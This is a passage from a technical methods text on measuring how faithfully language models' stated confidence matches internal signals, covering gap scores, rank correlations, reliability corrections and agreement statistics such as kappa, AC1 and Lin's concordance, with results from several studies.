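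Statements can be informative and still score below the best constant. The eight stated values score .7375, lower than the .80 for a constant .55, because they are too high overall.

### The sampling noise floor

Even a perfectly faithful model can't score 1 when the internal signal comes from a limited number of samples. Suppose a model would repeat an answer half the time and says it is 50% sure. If researchers draw ten more answers, the number that agree with the first follows a binomial distribution, and exactly five will agree only 25% of the time. Four or six agreements produce a gap of .1, three or seven a gap of .2, and so on. The average gap, weighted by probability, is .123.

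| Independent samples | Average gap if true consistency is .5 | Average gap if true consistency is .9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | .188 | .118 |
| 10 | .123 | .070 |
| 20 | .088 | .051 |
| 100 | .040 | .024 |

This *noise floor* falls roughly with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes about four times as many. It disappears when a model always gives the same answer, so two equally faithful models can get different scores if one is asked harder questions and varies its answers more. With 20 samples and true consistency spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average floor is about .07, so a perfectly faithful model would score about .93.

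Researchers can estimate the floor for their own data by treating each stated confidence as the true consistency, simulating the samples, and computing the gap that chance alone would produce. Squared gaps are easier to correct. Sampling adds p(1 − p)/k to the expected squared gap, where p is the true consistency and k is the number of samples. Researchers can subtract an unbiased estimate of that amount, I(1 − I)/(k − 1), where I is the observed share of agreements.

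Rating hedged prose also adds noise to the measure of stated confidence. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared its judge's decisiveness ratings with human ones. The mean squared difference was .019 for short answers and .038 for longer texts, or typical errors of about .14 and .19. Some of the gap between a model's hedges and its internal confidence may therefore be the judge's error.

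### What models score

*MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on ten datasets, with 1,000 questions from each. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, average cMFG ranged from .36 to .54. The models rarely hedged, so the table of baselines predicts scores near .5. The lower scores may reflect bins with few or no answers.

Adding a sentence that asked the model to express uncertainty, and picking the best of several wordings for each dataset, raised the range to .50–.62. *MetaFaith* then tried system prompts that describe the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and list hedges it could use. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and works, many of them obscure, these prompts raised GPT-4o mini's score from .57 to .75 and Llama 3.1 70B's from .53 to as much as .74.

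A control experiment makes it less clear that the prompts improve scores by helping models consult their internal state. Prompts that only listed hedges, with no description of self-awareness, brought both models to .68 or .69. Across the four models in this experiment, the hedges alone accounted for between half and four-fifths of the gain. A model can raise its cMFG a lot just by using more moderate language, since "always .5" scores .25 higher than "always 1".

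*MetaFaith* compares each response with 20 others generated by beam search, which looks for the most probable responses instead of drawing them at random. The noise floors above apply to independent samples, so they are only a rough guide here.

Faithfulness and ordinary calibration were only loosely related. *MetaFaith* computed ECE from internal confidence and accuracy and correlated it with cMFG. The correlations for the 16 models ranged from −.31 to .58. Lower ECE is better, so a positive correlation means that a model was more faithful where its internal confidence was less well calibrated. Two methods designed to improve calibration lowered GPT-4o mini's cMFG on PopQA from .57 to .13 and .21.

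Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tested three newer proprietary models, all with a prompt that encourages self-awareness and hedging:

| Model | cMFG | cMFG\* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .54 | .70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | .59 | .66 |
| GPT-5 | .51 | .61 |

The choice of score changes which Gemini model looks more faithful, and it raises Gemini 3.1 Pro's result by .16 even though the model's behavior is the same. None of the three models reaches the .75 that always stating "50%" would get over the full range, so their wording is still a poor guide to how confident they are internally.

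### Three internal signals for one reasoning trace

Gani and colleagues studied models that reason in writing before they answer. They split each reasoning trace into steps and rated the decisiveness of each step. They then estimated its internal confidence in three ways:

- *Recurrent Confidence Chain* combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step, using the model's activations to judge how strongly the step is linked to the previous one. It carries part of the earlier confidence forward.
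- *DeepConf* measures how strongly the model favors a few tokens over the alternatives at each point in the text.
- *Sampling consistency* restarts the model just before a step, draws ten continuations and counts how many are consistent with the original step.

The study covered seven models. These are the average cMFG\* scores over five datasets for two of them, a small model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and the larger QwQ-32B:

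| Internal signal | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent Confidence Chain | .771 | .734 |
| DeepConf | .784 | .759 |
| Sampling consistency | .660 | .674 |

Changing the internal signal moved a model's score by around .1, while the two models never differed by more than .04. The smaller model did better on the first two signals and worse on the third. A claim that one model is more faithful than another therefore needs to specify the internal signal, and a small difference on one signal is weak evidence for it.

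A model could score high without answering accurately. DeepSeek-R1-8B got only 6.3% of a set of expert-level questions right, yet its cMFG\* on them was between .65 and .79.

Gani and colleagues also compared ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning traces. On graduate-level science questions, this training made Llama 3.1 8B write with more hesitation and self-correction, which lowered its average decisiveness from .80 to .46. But its internal confidence rose slightly, from .84 to .89 on the activation-based signal, and cMFG\* fell from .82 to .53. Prompts like those in *MetaFaith* barely changed the reasoning models' average scores.

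### Training a model to close the gap

Other researchers train models to narrow the gap. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) built a set of answers whose hedges match how consistently the model answers when sampled repeatedly, then fine-tuned the model on them. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues use reinforcement learning, which generates several responses to a question, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

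In their method, the model writes a confidence after each sentence. For each question, it generates 32 responses, which also serve to measure sampling consistency. The main reward for a sentence is:

reward = 1 − (stated confidence − sampling consistency)²

Sampling noise lowers this reward on average, but by the same amount whatever number the model states, so stating the expected consistency still earns the highest average reward. Other, smaller rewards encourage correct answers, calibration and the right format.

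*Reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback* (RLMF) takes its name from a second question, which requires the model to predict how well its stated confidences match its sampling consistency. Among responses with above-average faithfulness, those with better predictions get a stronger training signal.

Average cMFG\* over ten datasets came out as follows:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
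|---|---|---|
| Original model | .60 | .54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | .67 | .63 |
| Fine-tuning on hedged answers | .66 | .67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the second question | .77 | .51 |
| RLMF | .84 | .83 |
| RLMF, with numbers rewritten as hedges | .82 | .83 |

The original Llama model's .60 may be on the older cMFG scale, because its scores on all ten datasets are identical to the cMFG scores that *MetaFaith* had published for the same model with its best prompts. The model still improves on cMFG, from .52 to .82, when Liu, Caciularu and colleagues report both measures.

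These gains are large compared with the baselines. Always stating 50% confidence would score .75 over the full range, and sampling noise would limit a perfectly faithful model to about .93. The trained models also did about equally well at high and low internal confidence, which no constant stated confidence could do. So on new questions, their stated confidence is informative about how consistently they answer.

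It is less certain how far the skill transfers to new kinds of question. The reinforcement learning used only questions from PopQA, but an earlier round of fine-tuning, meant to teach the output format, used 200 questions from each of the ten evaluation datasets, with the measured consistency as the target confidence. The models had therefore been trained on suitable confidences for all ten kinds of question before the test.

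A smaller gap also doesn't show which signal changed. Training changes the model's answers as well as its stated confidence, and Llama's accuracy rose from .31 to .41. When a model's answers become more consistent, its stated confidence can match them more easily, because it can state a confidence near 1 and there is little sampling noise. Researchers can check for this by reporting the average of each signal before and after training.

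The gain also does not show that the model uses its internal state, since it could have learned which kinds of question tend to produce inconsistent answers. Because sampling consistency is both the training target and the test, an error that affects it, such as a falsehood the model always repeats, goes uncorrected. A harder test would score the trained model against an internal signal not used in training. Some of the improvement might not carry over to that signal, given how much the three signals for reasoning traces disagreed.

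### When the two signals have no common unit

Subtracting one signal from the other makes sense only if both use the same unit. Stated confidence and sampling consistency both run from 0 to 1 and can each represent a share of cases.

DeepConf has no such natural scale. It averages the negative log probabilities of the five most likely next tokens. If one token has nearly all the probability, the other four have tiny probabilities and the score is high. To get a number between 0 and 1, Gani and colleagues divide by 8 and cap the result at 1. They chose 8 after looking at the range of scores in preliminary experiments.

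Suppose the top token has a probability of .99 and the next four have .0025 each. The raw score is 4.8, which becomes .60 when divided by 8. Dividing by 6 instead would give .80. A step that sounds 80% certain would have a gap of .20 with a divisor of 8 and no gap with a divisor of 6. The cMFG\* scores for DeepConf therefore depend partly on the choice of divisor.

The same problem is worse for probe scores, because doubling the length of the probe's direction doubles every score. Suppose a model rates its happiness 6, 7 and 8 at three points in a conversation, and the probe scores are 1, 2 and 3. If researchers add 5 to each probe score, the gap is 0 every time. They could also stretch the observed range of probe scores to fill the 0–9 rating scale, which would make the scores 0, 4.5 and 9 and the average gap 3.2, and they would have no basis in the data for choosing between the two rules.

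Researchers could learn a mapping by fitting a formula that predicts the ratings from the probe scores. But this uses the ratings to set the scale of the probe scores, so any constant bias in the ratings becomes part of the mapping and disappears from the gap. If the model always rates itself two points too happy, the fitted formula will add those two points to the probe scores.

A learned mapping may also fail on new material. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* maps each hedge to the model's average internal confidence when using it. For GPT-5, the mapping's predictions of internal confidence were off by .11 on new questions from the same dataset and by .26 on other datasets. Researchers should therefore fit a mapping on one set of data, test it on another, and report the gap as a property of the model and the mapping together. In the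 happiness example, both rules preserve the order of the probe scores, which matches the order of the ratings.

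## Scoring the order: rank correlation and its correction for noise

Rank correlations use only the order in which each signal ranks the answers, so researchers can compute them without putting the two signals on a common scale. A score of 1 means the orders are the same, −1 means they are opposite, and a score near 0 means neither order helps predict the other. The three common versions differ mainly in how they treat ties, which matters because models repeatedly state the same few round numbers.

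### Three coefficients on the eight answers

*Spearman's rho* is the ordinary correlation coefficient computed on ranks, where the lowest value gets rank 1, the next gets rank 2, and so on. Tied values each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so in the eight-question example the two lowest stated confidences, both .7, each get rank 1.5.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
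| Rank of internal confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Rank of stated confidence | 1.5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 7 |

Both rows average 4.5. Multiplying each question's two distances from 4.5 and adding the products gives 32. The squared distances add up to 42 for the internal ranks and 37.5 for the stated ones, so:

rho = 32 / √(42 × 37.5) = .81

*Kendall's tau-b* compares answers two at a time. Eight answers make 28 pairs. In 19 of them, the answer with the higher internal confidence also has the higher stated confidence. The order is reversed in 2 pairs (questions 2 and 3, and questions 5 and 6), and the stated confidences are equal in the other 7. Tau-b divides the surplus of matching pairs by the geometric mean of the number of pairs that each signal leaves untied:

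tau-b = (19 − 2) / √(28 × 21) = .70

*Goodman and Kruskal's gamma* ignores every pair with a tie in either signal:

gamma = (19 − 2) / (19 + 2) = .81

Tau-b is usually lower than rho on the same data, so a tau-b of .70 in one paper doesn't necessarily mean weaker agreement than a rho of .81 in another.

### Round numbers and ties

Gamma doesn't penalize ties. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 99 answers and 50% in one, the answer with the lowest internal confidence. Gamma is 1 because all 99 untied pairs are in the same order on both measures, while rho is .17 and tau-b is .14. Gamma measures only whether the distinctions the model states match the order of its internal confidence. Rho and tau-b also fall when the model makes few distinctions, which users would usually want the score to reflect.

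Real models come fairly close to this example. The six models that Dai and Wang tested on a scale from 0 to 100 each used only 15 to 28 different numbers out of the 101 available. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that Qwen3-32B used eight different numbers on one dataset, and that more than half of its replies were exactly 95%.

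Ties also break a popular shortcut for computing rho:

rho = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an answer's two ranks and n is the number of answers. The shortcut equals rho only if neither signal has ties. With the few ties in the eight-question example, it gives .82 instead of .81, a harmless difference. But if the model had stated .9 every time, all eight stated ranks would be 4.5, the squared differences would add up to 42, and the shortcut would give .50, as it does for a constant statement with any number of answers. The proper formula is undefined here because it divides by zero.

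The table shows what happens when a share of the replies is one repeated number. The values apply when there are many answers and no other ties. The two maximums also require a model that otherwise orders its answers perfectly.

| Share of replies with the same number | Highest possible rho | Highest possible tau-b | Shortcut result if the signals are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | .94 | .87 | .06 |
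| 70% | .81 | .71 | .17 |
| 90% | .52 | .44 | .36 |
| 98% | .24 | .20 | .47 |
| 100% | undefined | undefined | .50 |

The 98% row is realistic. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Gemma 4 31B answered 100 on more than 98% of the questions in one dataset, and the paper's numeric analysis excludes that case. Excluding such cases is reasonable, but it makes the stated signal look better on average than it is, so papers should report how many they dropped.

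Researchers can break most ties by using the expected value of a stated confidence instead of the number the model wrote. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* reports that, with Qwen3-32B, this raised the number of distinct values per dataset from at most 12 to at least 630. Using expected values raises the highest possible score, but it also changes the stated signal somewhat, since they had an average rho of .89 with the written numbers.

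The internal signal can have ties too, because sampling consistency takes only a few values with four samples per question. The same paper compared five confidence methods by measuring accuracy as a system rejects more of its least confident answers. Sampling consistency ranked first when the accuracy curve used straight lines between the few available thresholds, and last when it used steps. Steps are correct here because no thresholds exist between the available ones.

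### When ignoring overstatement helps

All three coefficients would stay the same if a model added .1 to every stated confidence in the example, or if it squared every number. The coefficients depend only on the order of the values and the ties among them.

Rank correlation is useful when only the order matters. A company that sends the least confident 10% of answers to a human reviewer doesn't need to know whether their confidence is 60% or 80%. Rank correlation is also useful when the signals have no common unit, like a happiness rating and a probe score. But a user who reads "95%" and skips a check relies on the number itself, so a gap measure is more informative for that user.

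The reverse can also happen. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that Llama-3-8B's stated and token confidence had similar averages, but the rank correlation between them was weak or negative in most cases. Comparing the averages alone would have suggested that the model reports its confidence well.

Overstatement preserves the order of the answers only if it is the same for every answer. A model that overstates its confidence by .3 in chemistry but not at all in geography will rank some chemistry answers above geography answers in which it is internally more confident. Overstatement can also create ties at the top of the scale, because a model that adds .3 has to state a confidence of 1 for every answer with an internal confidence above .7.

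### From multiple choice to translation

*Confidence Under the Hood* (Kumar, Morabito et al., 2024) introduced the term *confidence-probability alignment* and defined it as the rho between a model's token confidence and its stated certainty. The models answered multiple-choice questions. A second prompt then presented the question, the options and the answer, and asked for one of six labels from "very certain" to "very uncertain". Rho suits these labels because it uses only their order.

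| Model | Rho across five datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | .35 to .47 |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-003 | .25 to .40 |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-002 | .13 to .19 |
| GPT-3, text-davinci-001 | −.04 to .01 |
| Zephyr-7B | −.14 to .15 |
| Phi-2 | −.05 to .07 |

The newer OpenAI models did better, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better access to their own confidence. The two smallest models sometimes failed to choose a label. The second prompt also attributed the answer to "a language model" without revealing that it was the model's own, to avoid bias in its favor, so the reply may be closer to a review of someone else's answer than to a self-report.

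Kumar and colleagues say that combining labels, visible options and third-person wording in the prompt gives the best alignment. But for text-davinci-003, this full prompt raised rho on three datasets and lowered it on two compared with a plain numerical scale, and the average rho over all five was .31 with either prompt.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, used an even coarser stated signal. Four models answered factual questions and labeled each answer "certain" or "uncertain". Across eight combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation (rho) between these labels and token confidence ranged from .13 to .38.

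If a signal has only two values, rho cannot exceed √(3pq), where p and q are the shares of the two replies. On questions taken from Google searches, Llama 2's reply was "uncertain" 19% of the time, which limits its rho to .68. Mistral's was "uncertain" 48% of the time, which limits its rho to .87. Llama 2 scored .24 and Mistral .37. Dividing each score by its limit gives gamma, which is about .35 for Llama 2 and .43 for Mistral. Some of Mistral's lead in rho therefore comes from its more even split between the two replies.

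Both papers print the shortcut formula but may not have used it, since standard software handles ties correctly. When one signal has two values and the other has no ties, the correct rho is √1.5, or about 1.22, times tau-b. All eight pairs of coefficients in Ni and colleagues' results fit that ratio within rounding, so the team very probably used the versions that handle ties correctly.

*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) studied this question in machine translation, where a model's confidence can vary from word to word. Aya23 and Llama3-70B translated English into five languages. The researchers then asked the models to state their confidence in parts of the translation in five ways, including listing doubtful passages, giving each word a number, and giving each token a label.

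There was little or no correlation with token probability or entropy. Averaged over languages, rho ranged from −.07 to .17, depending on the model and method. Asking for a number for each word gave the highest correlations, averaging .13 for Aya23 and .16 to .17 for Llama3-70B.

The models could state any number from 0 to 1, but every number they gave was a multiple of .1. For Aya23's words, 97% of the numbers were multiples of .2, so the numerical scale gave hardly more detail than six labels would have. These ties can't explain the whole result, though, because they would allow a much higher rho unless nearly all the replies were the same number.

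The two signals may also measure different things. If several synonyms would fit, each gets a modest probability even when the model is fully confident that the chosen word is acceptable. When Marashian and colleagues assigned a word's stated confidence to all of its tokens, the later tokens may have had high probabilities only because the first one made them easy to predict.

The two kinds of signal did about equally poorly at finding the errors that human annotators had marked. They may detect different errors, so a rho near 0 doesn't show that either signal is useless.

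### How pooling misleads

Ni and colleagues also sorted the answers by token confidence, divided them into ten equal bins and correlated the bin averages. Rho rose to between .75 and .95 in six of the eight cases. For ChatGPT on the Google questions, it went from .22 to .95.

Averaging within bins removes most of the variation between individual answers and leaves the trend. Suppose a model says "certain" for 80% of the answers in the bin with the lowest internal confidence, 81% in the next, and so on up to 89%. The binned rho is 1, but the rho over individual answers is about .08. A user who sees one "certain" learns almost nothing about the model's internal confidence in that answer.

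Mixing different kinds of question can create a correlation that no single kind has. In this invented example, the two signals run in opposite directions within each topic:

| Topic | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Rho within the topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | .2, .3, .4 | .70, .65, .60 | −1 |
| Geography | .7, .8, .9 | .95, .90, .85 | −1 |

Pooling all six answers gives a rho of .54, because the model is more confident about geography than chemistry on both signals. It could get this score just by being less confident about chemistry, the harder subject.

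Pooling conversations can also hide a correlation. Suppose a model rates its happiness 6, 7 and 8 during one conversation while the probe scores are 1, 2 and 3. In another conversation the ratings are 3, 4 and 5, but cheerful wording lifts the probe scores to 4, 5 and 6. Rho is 1 within each conversation and −.54 when the two are pooled.

Drift over a conversation has similar effects. If the user becomes friendlier over ten turns, ratings and probe scores may both rise, and they will correlate even if their smaller ups and downs are unrelated. If one signal rises over the conversation and the other falls, the drift can hide real agreement between them from turn to turn.

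Pooling models is risky for the same reason. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models whose average stated confidence ranged from 62 to 88 out of 100. Within each model, confidence was a poor guide to correctness. Claude Fable 5 had the only significant positive correlation, at .12, while three models were more confident when they were wrong. A correlation over all six would largely reflect differences in how the models use the scale.

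### Estimates within groups

The simplest remedy is to compute rho within each topic or conversation and average the results. Small groups make this noisy. With three answers and no ties, rho can only be −1, −.5, .5 or 1.

*Partial correlation* removes the part of each signal that a third variable predicts and correlates what is left. For a third variable Z, the formula is:

r(S, I without Z) = (r_SI − r_SZ × r_IZ) / √((1 − r_SZ²)(1 − r_IZ²))

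If stated and internal confidence correlate at .50, and each correlates at .60 with question difficulty, the partial correlation is (.50 − .36) / .64, or .22.

Confidence should follow difficulty, so controlling for difficulty also removes much of what both signals are supposed to measure. The partial correlation of .22 is therefore not the true agreement. It measures only how well the two signals agree in ranking confidence among equally difficult questions. Controlling for turn number is safer, although it would also remove any real change in mood over the conversation.

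*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* uses a similar method for a different purpose. It removes the part of verbalized confidence that token confidence predicts. The remainder still predicted whether the model would later abstain, so it isn't just noise, but it separated right from wrong answers hardly better than chance.

A *mixed model* handles many groups at once by giving each its own baseline:

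stated signal = group baseline + slope × internal signal + error

The slope can vary between groups too, and estimates for groups with few answers draw on data from the other groups. Mixed models suit mood ratings because the many turns in a conversation resemble one another, and treating them as independent would make the result look more certain than it is.

Even with a separate baseline for each conversation, the slope can mix differences within conversations with differences between them, unless researchers also subtract each conversation's average from the internal signal or include that average as another predictor. Unlike rho, the slope also depends on the units of both signals.

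The pooled result is still useful because a system that handles both chemistry and geography benefits if the model is less confident about the harder subject. Reporting both results shows how much of the agreement comes from the subject and how much from the individual answer.

### Reliability

Noise in either signal lowers the correlation between them. A signal's *reliability* is the share of its variation that would recur if researchers measured the same answers again. They can estimate it by measuring each answer twice and correlating the two sets of measurements.

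The reliability estimate depends on what researchers repeat. If they send a model the same prompt twice and always take the most probable token, they will get nearly the same number twice, and the reliability will be close to 1 only because nothing could vary. Rewording the question is a harder test because it counts any sensitivity to wording as noise. It is the better choice if the aim is to learn about the model's confidence rather than its reaction to one sentence.

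For sampling consistency, researchers can split the samples for each question into halves and correlate the two sets of shares. Each half has fewer samples than the full set, so this understates the reliability. The Spearman–Brown formula adjusts for the difference:

reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

If two sets of ten samples correlate at .60, the reliability of all twenty is .75.

Reliability also depends on how widely the model's confidence varies across the questions. If its stated confidence is between 90% and 95% on every question, a small amount of noise can reshuffle the whole order. The same amount would hardly change the order if its confidence ranged from 10% to 95%.

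### Spearman's correction for attenuation

Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of S × reliability of I)

With an observed correlation of .30 and reliabilities of .50 and .60, the corrected correlation is .30 / √(.50 × .60), or about .55. Strictly, the formula applies to ordinary correlations, but researchers also use it for rank correlations. *The reliability paradox*, for instance, applies it to the rho between tests of how well people control their responses.

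The corrected figure is much less certain than it looks. *Inference for Disattenuated Correlations* gives a standard error that includes the uncertainty in all three inputs. With 200 questions and typical standard errors, the 95% interval is about .17 to .43 for the observed .30 and about .31 to .79 for the corrected .55. The formula also assumes that the three inputs are estimated independently, which isn't true if they all come from the same answers.

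With noisier measures, the correction can produce impossible values. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* simulated tests with a true correlation of .80, and the corrected values ranged from .38 to 1.72.

Reducing the noise is usually better than correcting for it. Averaging each signal over five rewordings would raise reliabilities of .50 and .60 to about .83 and .88, if the noise in different rewordings is unrelated. The observed correlation would then rise from .30 to about .47, leaving little to correct.

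Noise doesn't explain every low correlation. If stated confidence and token confidence correlate at .20, and their reliabilities are .64 and 1, the correction raises the correlation only to .25.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests another reason. Probes on a model's activations just before its answer explained 39% of the variance in verbalized confidence and 58% in token confidence. Most of what they explained in each signal was absent from the other. The paper concludes that both signals are incomplete readings of a richer internal state. If so, they would correlate imperfectly even without noise.

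### When the errors are correlated

The correction assumes that the noise in one signal is unrelated to the noise in the other. Suppose half of each signal's variation is noise, so both reliabilities are .50, and the repeatable halves correlate at .30.

| Correlation between the two signals' noise | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .15 | .30 |
| .4 | .35 | .70 |
| .8 | .55 | 1.10 |

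The correction gives the right answer only in the first row. Correlated noise could arise if researchers read both signals after the same wording of a question, and that wording happens to make the subject sound familiar. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives a version of the correction that subtracts the correlated noise, but researchers have to know how large that noise is to use it.

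Measuring the two signals in separate runs, with different wordings, removes errors specific to one run. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* partly does this by comparing token probabilities with ratings from the same run and from a different run.

Shared error that recurs in every run is harder to correct. In the report's equations, S = T + C + e₁ and I = T + C + e₂, suppose e₁ and e₂ are fresh random noise in each run, while the shared error C stays the same. The repeatable part of both signals is then T + C, so the corrected correlation converges to 1 as the amount of data grows, even if nearly all of the variation comes from C rather than the target T.

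A repeatable report can be wrong every time. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions and read the predictions with a probe. On medical topics left out of the training, the predictions of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated at .94 with how consistently it would choose the same option, but at .81 with the probability it gave to the correct option. The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, and asking again would produce the same overconfidence.

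On arithmetic, where the test questions were closer to the training questions, the same model's predictions correlated at .99 with its accuracy and .84 with its consistency. So training can teach a model to recognize some of its consistent mistakes, but Yax and colleagues needed the right answers for that training, and the skill did not carry over to more distant subjects.

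## Agreement statistics: correcting for chance and for offset

Rank correlation ignores a constant offset between two sets of numbers, and it gives little information when both signals are yes or no. Researchers who compare two doctors' diagnoses or two blood pressure monitors face the same problems and have developed statistics for them. Some correct for agreement expected by chance, and others penalize any difference between the numbers themselves.

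### Four scores for yes-or-no answers

Suppose researchers ask a model 100 yes-or-no questions about its own state and use a probe to get a second yes or no for each.

| | Internal yes | Internal no |
|---|---|---|
| Stated yes | 90 | 5 |
| Stated no | 5 | 0 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of questions on which the signals match, here 90%. It makes no allowance for chance, although two signals that are nearly always yes will usually match even if they have nothing to do with each other. Chance-corrected scores mostly have this form:

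score = (A_o − A_e) / (1 − A_e)

A_o is the observed agreement and A_e is the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means only as much agreement as expected by chance. The scores differ in how they define chance.

*Cohen's kappa* calculates chance agreement from each signal's share of yes answers, assuming the two signals' answers are unrelated. Each signal is yes on 95% of the questions, so by chance both would be yes on .95 × .95 of them and both no on .05 × .05, for a total of .905. Kappa is therefore (.90 − .905) / (1 − .905), or about −.05.

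*Krippendorff's alpha* pools all 200 answers and computes how often two answers drawn from the pool would differ. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to this expected disagreement, here 1 − .1000 / .0955, or about −.05. Pooling treats the two signals as interchangeable. Alpha can also handle missing answers, more than two signals, and numbers instead of categories.

*Gwet's AC1* counts an agreement as chance only if at least one rater was guessing. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* (Honda and Ohyama, 2020) explains that a rater who guesses between two answers matches the other rater half the time, so chance agreement is half the rate of guessing. Nobody can observe that rate, so Gwet approximates it by 4π(1 − π), where π is the average share of yes answers. The approximation is 1 when half the answers are yes and 0 when all the answers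 are the same. In the example it is .19, so chance agreement is .095 and AC1 is (.90 − .095) / (1 − .095), or about .89.

| Score | Assumption about chance | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | None | .90 |
| Cohen's kappa | Unrelated answers, with a separate yes rate for each signal | .905 | −.05 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Answers drawn from one shared pool | .905 | −.05 |
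| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing, which is rare when most answers are the same | .095 | .89 |

### Why kappa and AC1 part

*Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) uses the same 100 answers as one of its test cases. In another, five answers move from "both yes" to "both no". Percent agreement stays at 90% and AC1 hardly changes, from .89 to .88, but kappa rises from −.05 to .44. When nearly all the answers are yes, kappa depends almost entirely on the few that aren't.

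Kappa is the right score for testing whether one signal helps predict the other on a particular question, beyond what you could guess from how often each is yes. In the original example it doesn't help at all, since the probe reads yes whenever the model says no. AC1 is closer to the raw rate at which the signals match, with a correction for chance that nearly disappears when almost all the answers are yes or almost all are no.

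AC1 can therefore be high for unrelated signals, as Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement*. If two signals were each yes at random 95% of the time, they would agree on 90.5% of the questions and have an AC1 of .895, slightly higher than the .890 in the example. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer the B-statistic, which is .895 in the example but would be .90 for the unrelated signals.

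Statisticians disagree about which behavior is correct. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa's chance term treats every answer as if it had been random. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it is hard for any measure to be reliable when the subjects hardly differ. For self-reports, Kraemer's side seems more persuasive. People want a report that changes when the state changes, and a model that always answers yes doesn't give them that, however often the probe agrees. But a kappa near 0 doesn't show that the signals are bad, because the questions may include too few cases where the true answer is no.

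A reported kappa of 0 can also stand for an undefined value. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although raters agreed on 13 of 14 AI models for the first and all 14 for the second. The first is an ordinary case of the prevalence problem. With perfect agreement, as in the second, kappa is 1 if the raters used more than one category and undefined (0/0) if they used only one, so the 0.00 was presumably printed in place of an undefined result.

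Kappa can also be higher when two raters say yes at more different rates, even if they agree equally often. Shankar and Bangdiwala compare two cases with 60% agreement. When the raters say yes to 60% and 70% of the items, kappa is .13. When they say yes to 60% and 30%, it is .26. Less agreement is expected by chance when the rates differ more, so the same observed agreement gives a higher kappa. A model could therefore get a higher kappa because it claims a state far more often than its probe detects it.

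Reporting agreement on yes and on no separately is a simple precaution. Agreement on yes is twice the number of joint yes answers divided by all the yes answers, or 180/190 = .95 in the example. Agreement on no is 0/10 = 0, which can't be seen from the raw agreement of 90%. Menzner and Leidner also recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting it alongside the raw agreement, the share of yes answers and at least one alternative coefficient. Verbal labels are less helpful. A popular scale that Honda and Ohyama quote labels −.05 "poor" and .89 "almost perfect", but its creators called the cutoffs arbitrary.

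### Concordance, intraclass correlation and limits of agreement

Turning confidence into yes or no throws away most of the information. For numbers on a common scale, *Lin's concordance coefficient* measures how close the pairs come to being equal:

concordance = 2 × cov(S, I) / (var(S) + var(I) + (mean S − mean I)²)

The covariance, cov(S, I), is positive when the signals tend to be high on the same questions. In the eight-question example it is .0144. The variances are .0061 for stated confidence and .0525 for internal confidence, and the squared difference between the averages is .0689. Concordance is therefore .0288 / .1275, or .23.

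The denominator, .1275, is also the average squared gap we would expect between the signals if the stated confidences were shuffled at random among the eight questions. The actual average is .0988, which is 23% smaller. Concordance therefore corrects for chance too, using squared gaps in place of mismatched categories.

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of the variation in all the readings that comes from real differences between the questions. It has several versions, which treat the offset between the signals differently:

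- The *one-way* version treats the two readings of a question as interchangeable, so any offset counts as noise. It is .01 in the example.
- The *absolute agreement* version estimates the offset separately but still counts it as disagreement. It is .25.
- The *consistency* version ignores the offset. It is .49.

If a paper reports only "the ICC", readers can't tell which version it used. The absolute agreement version is the natural choice if users will take a stated 80% at face value. The consistency version suits a system that can subtract a known offset first.

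*Bland–Altman limits of agreement* describe the gap in the original units, so a user can interpret them directly. They are the average difference plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations of the differences, and about 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences follow a normal distribution. In the example, stated confidence exceeds internal confidence by .2625 on average, with a standard deviation of .185, so the limits are −.10 and .62. The model may therefore understate its internal confidence by 10 points or overstate it by 62.

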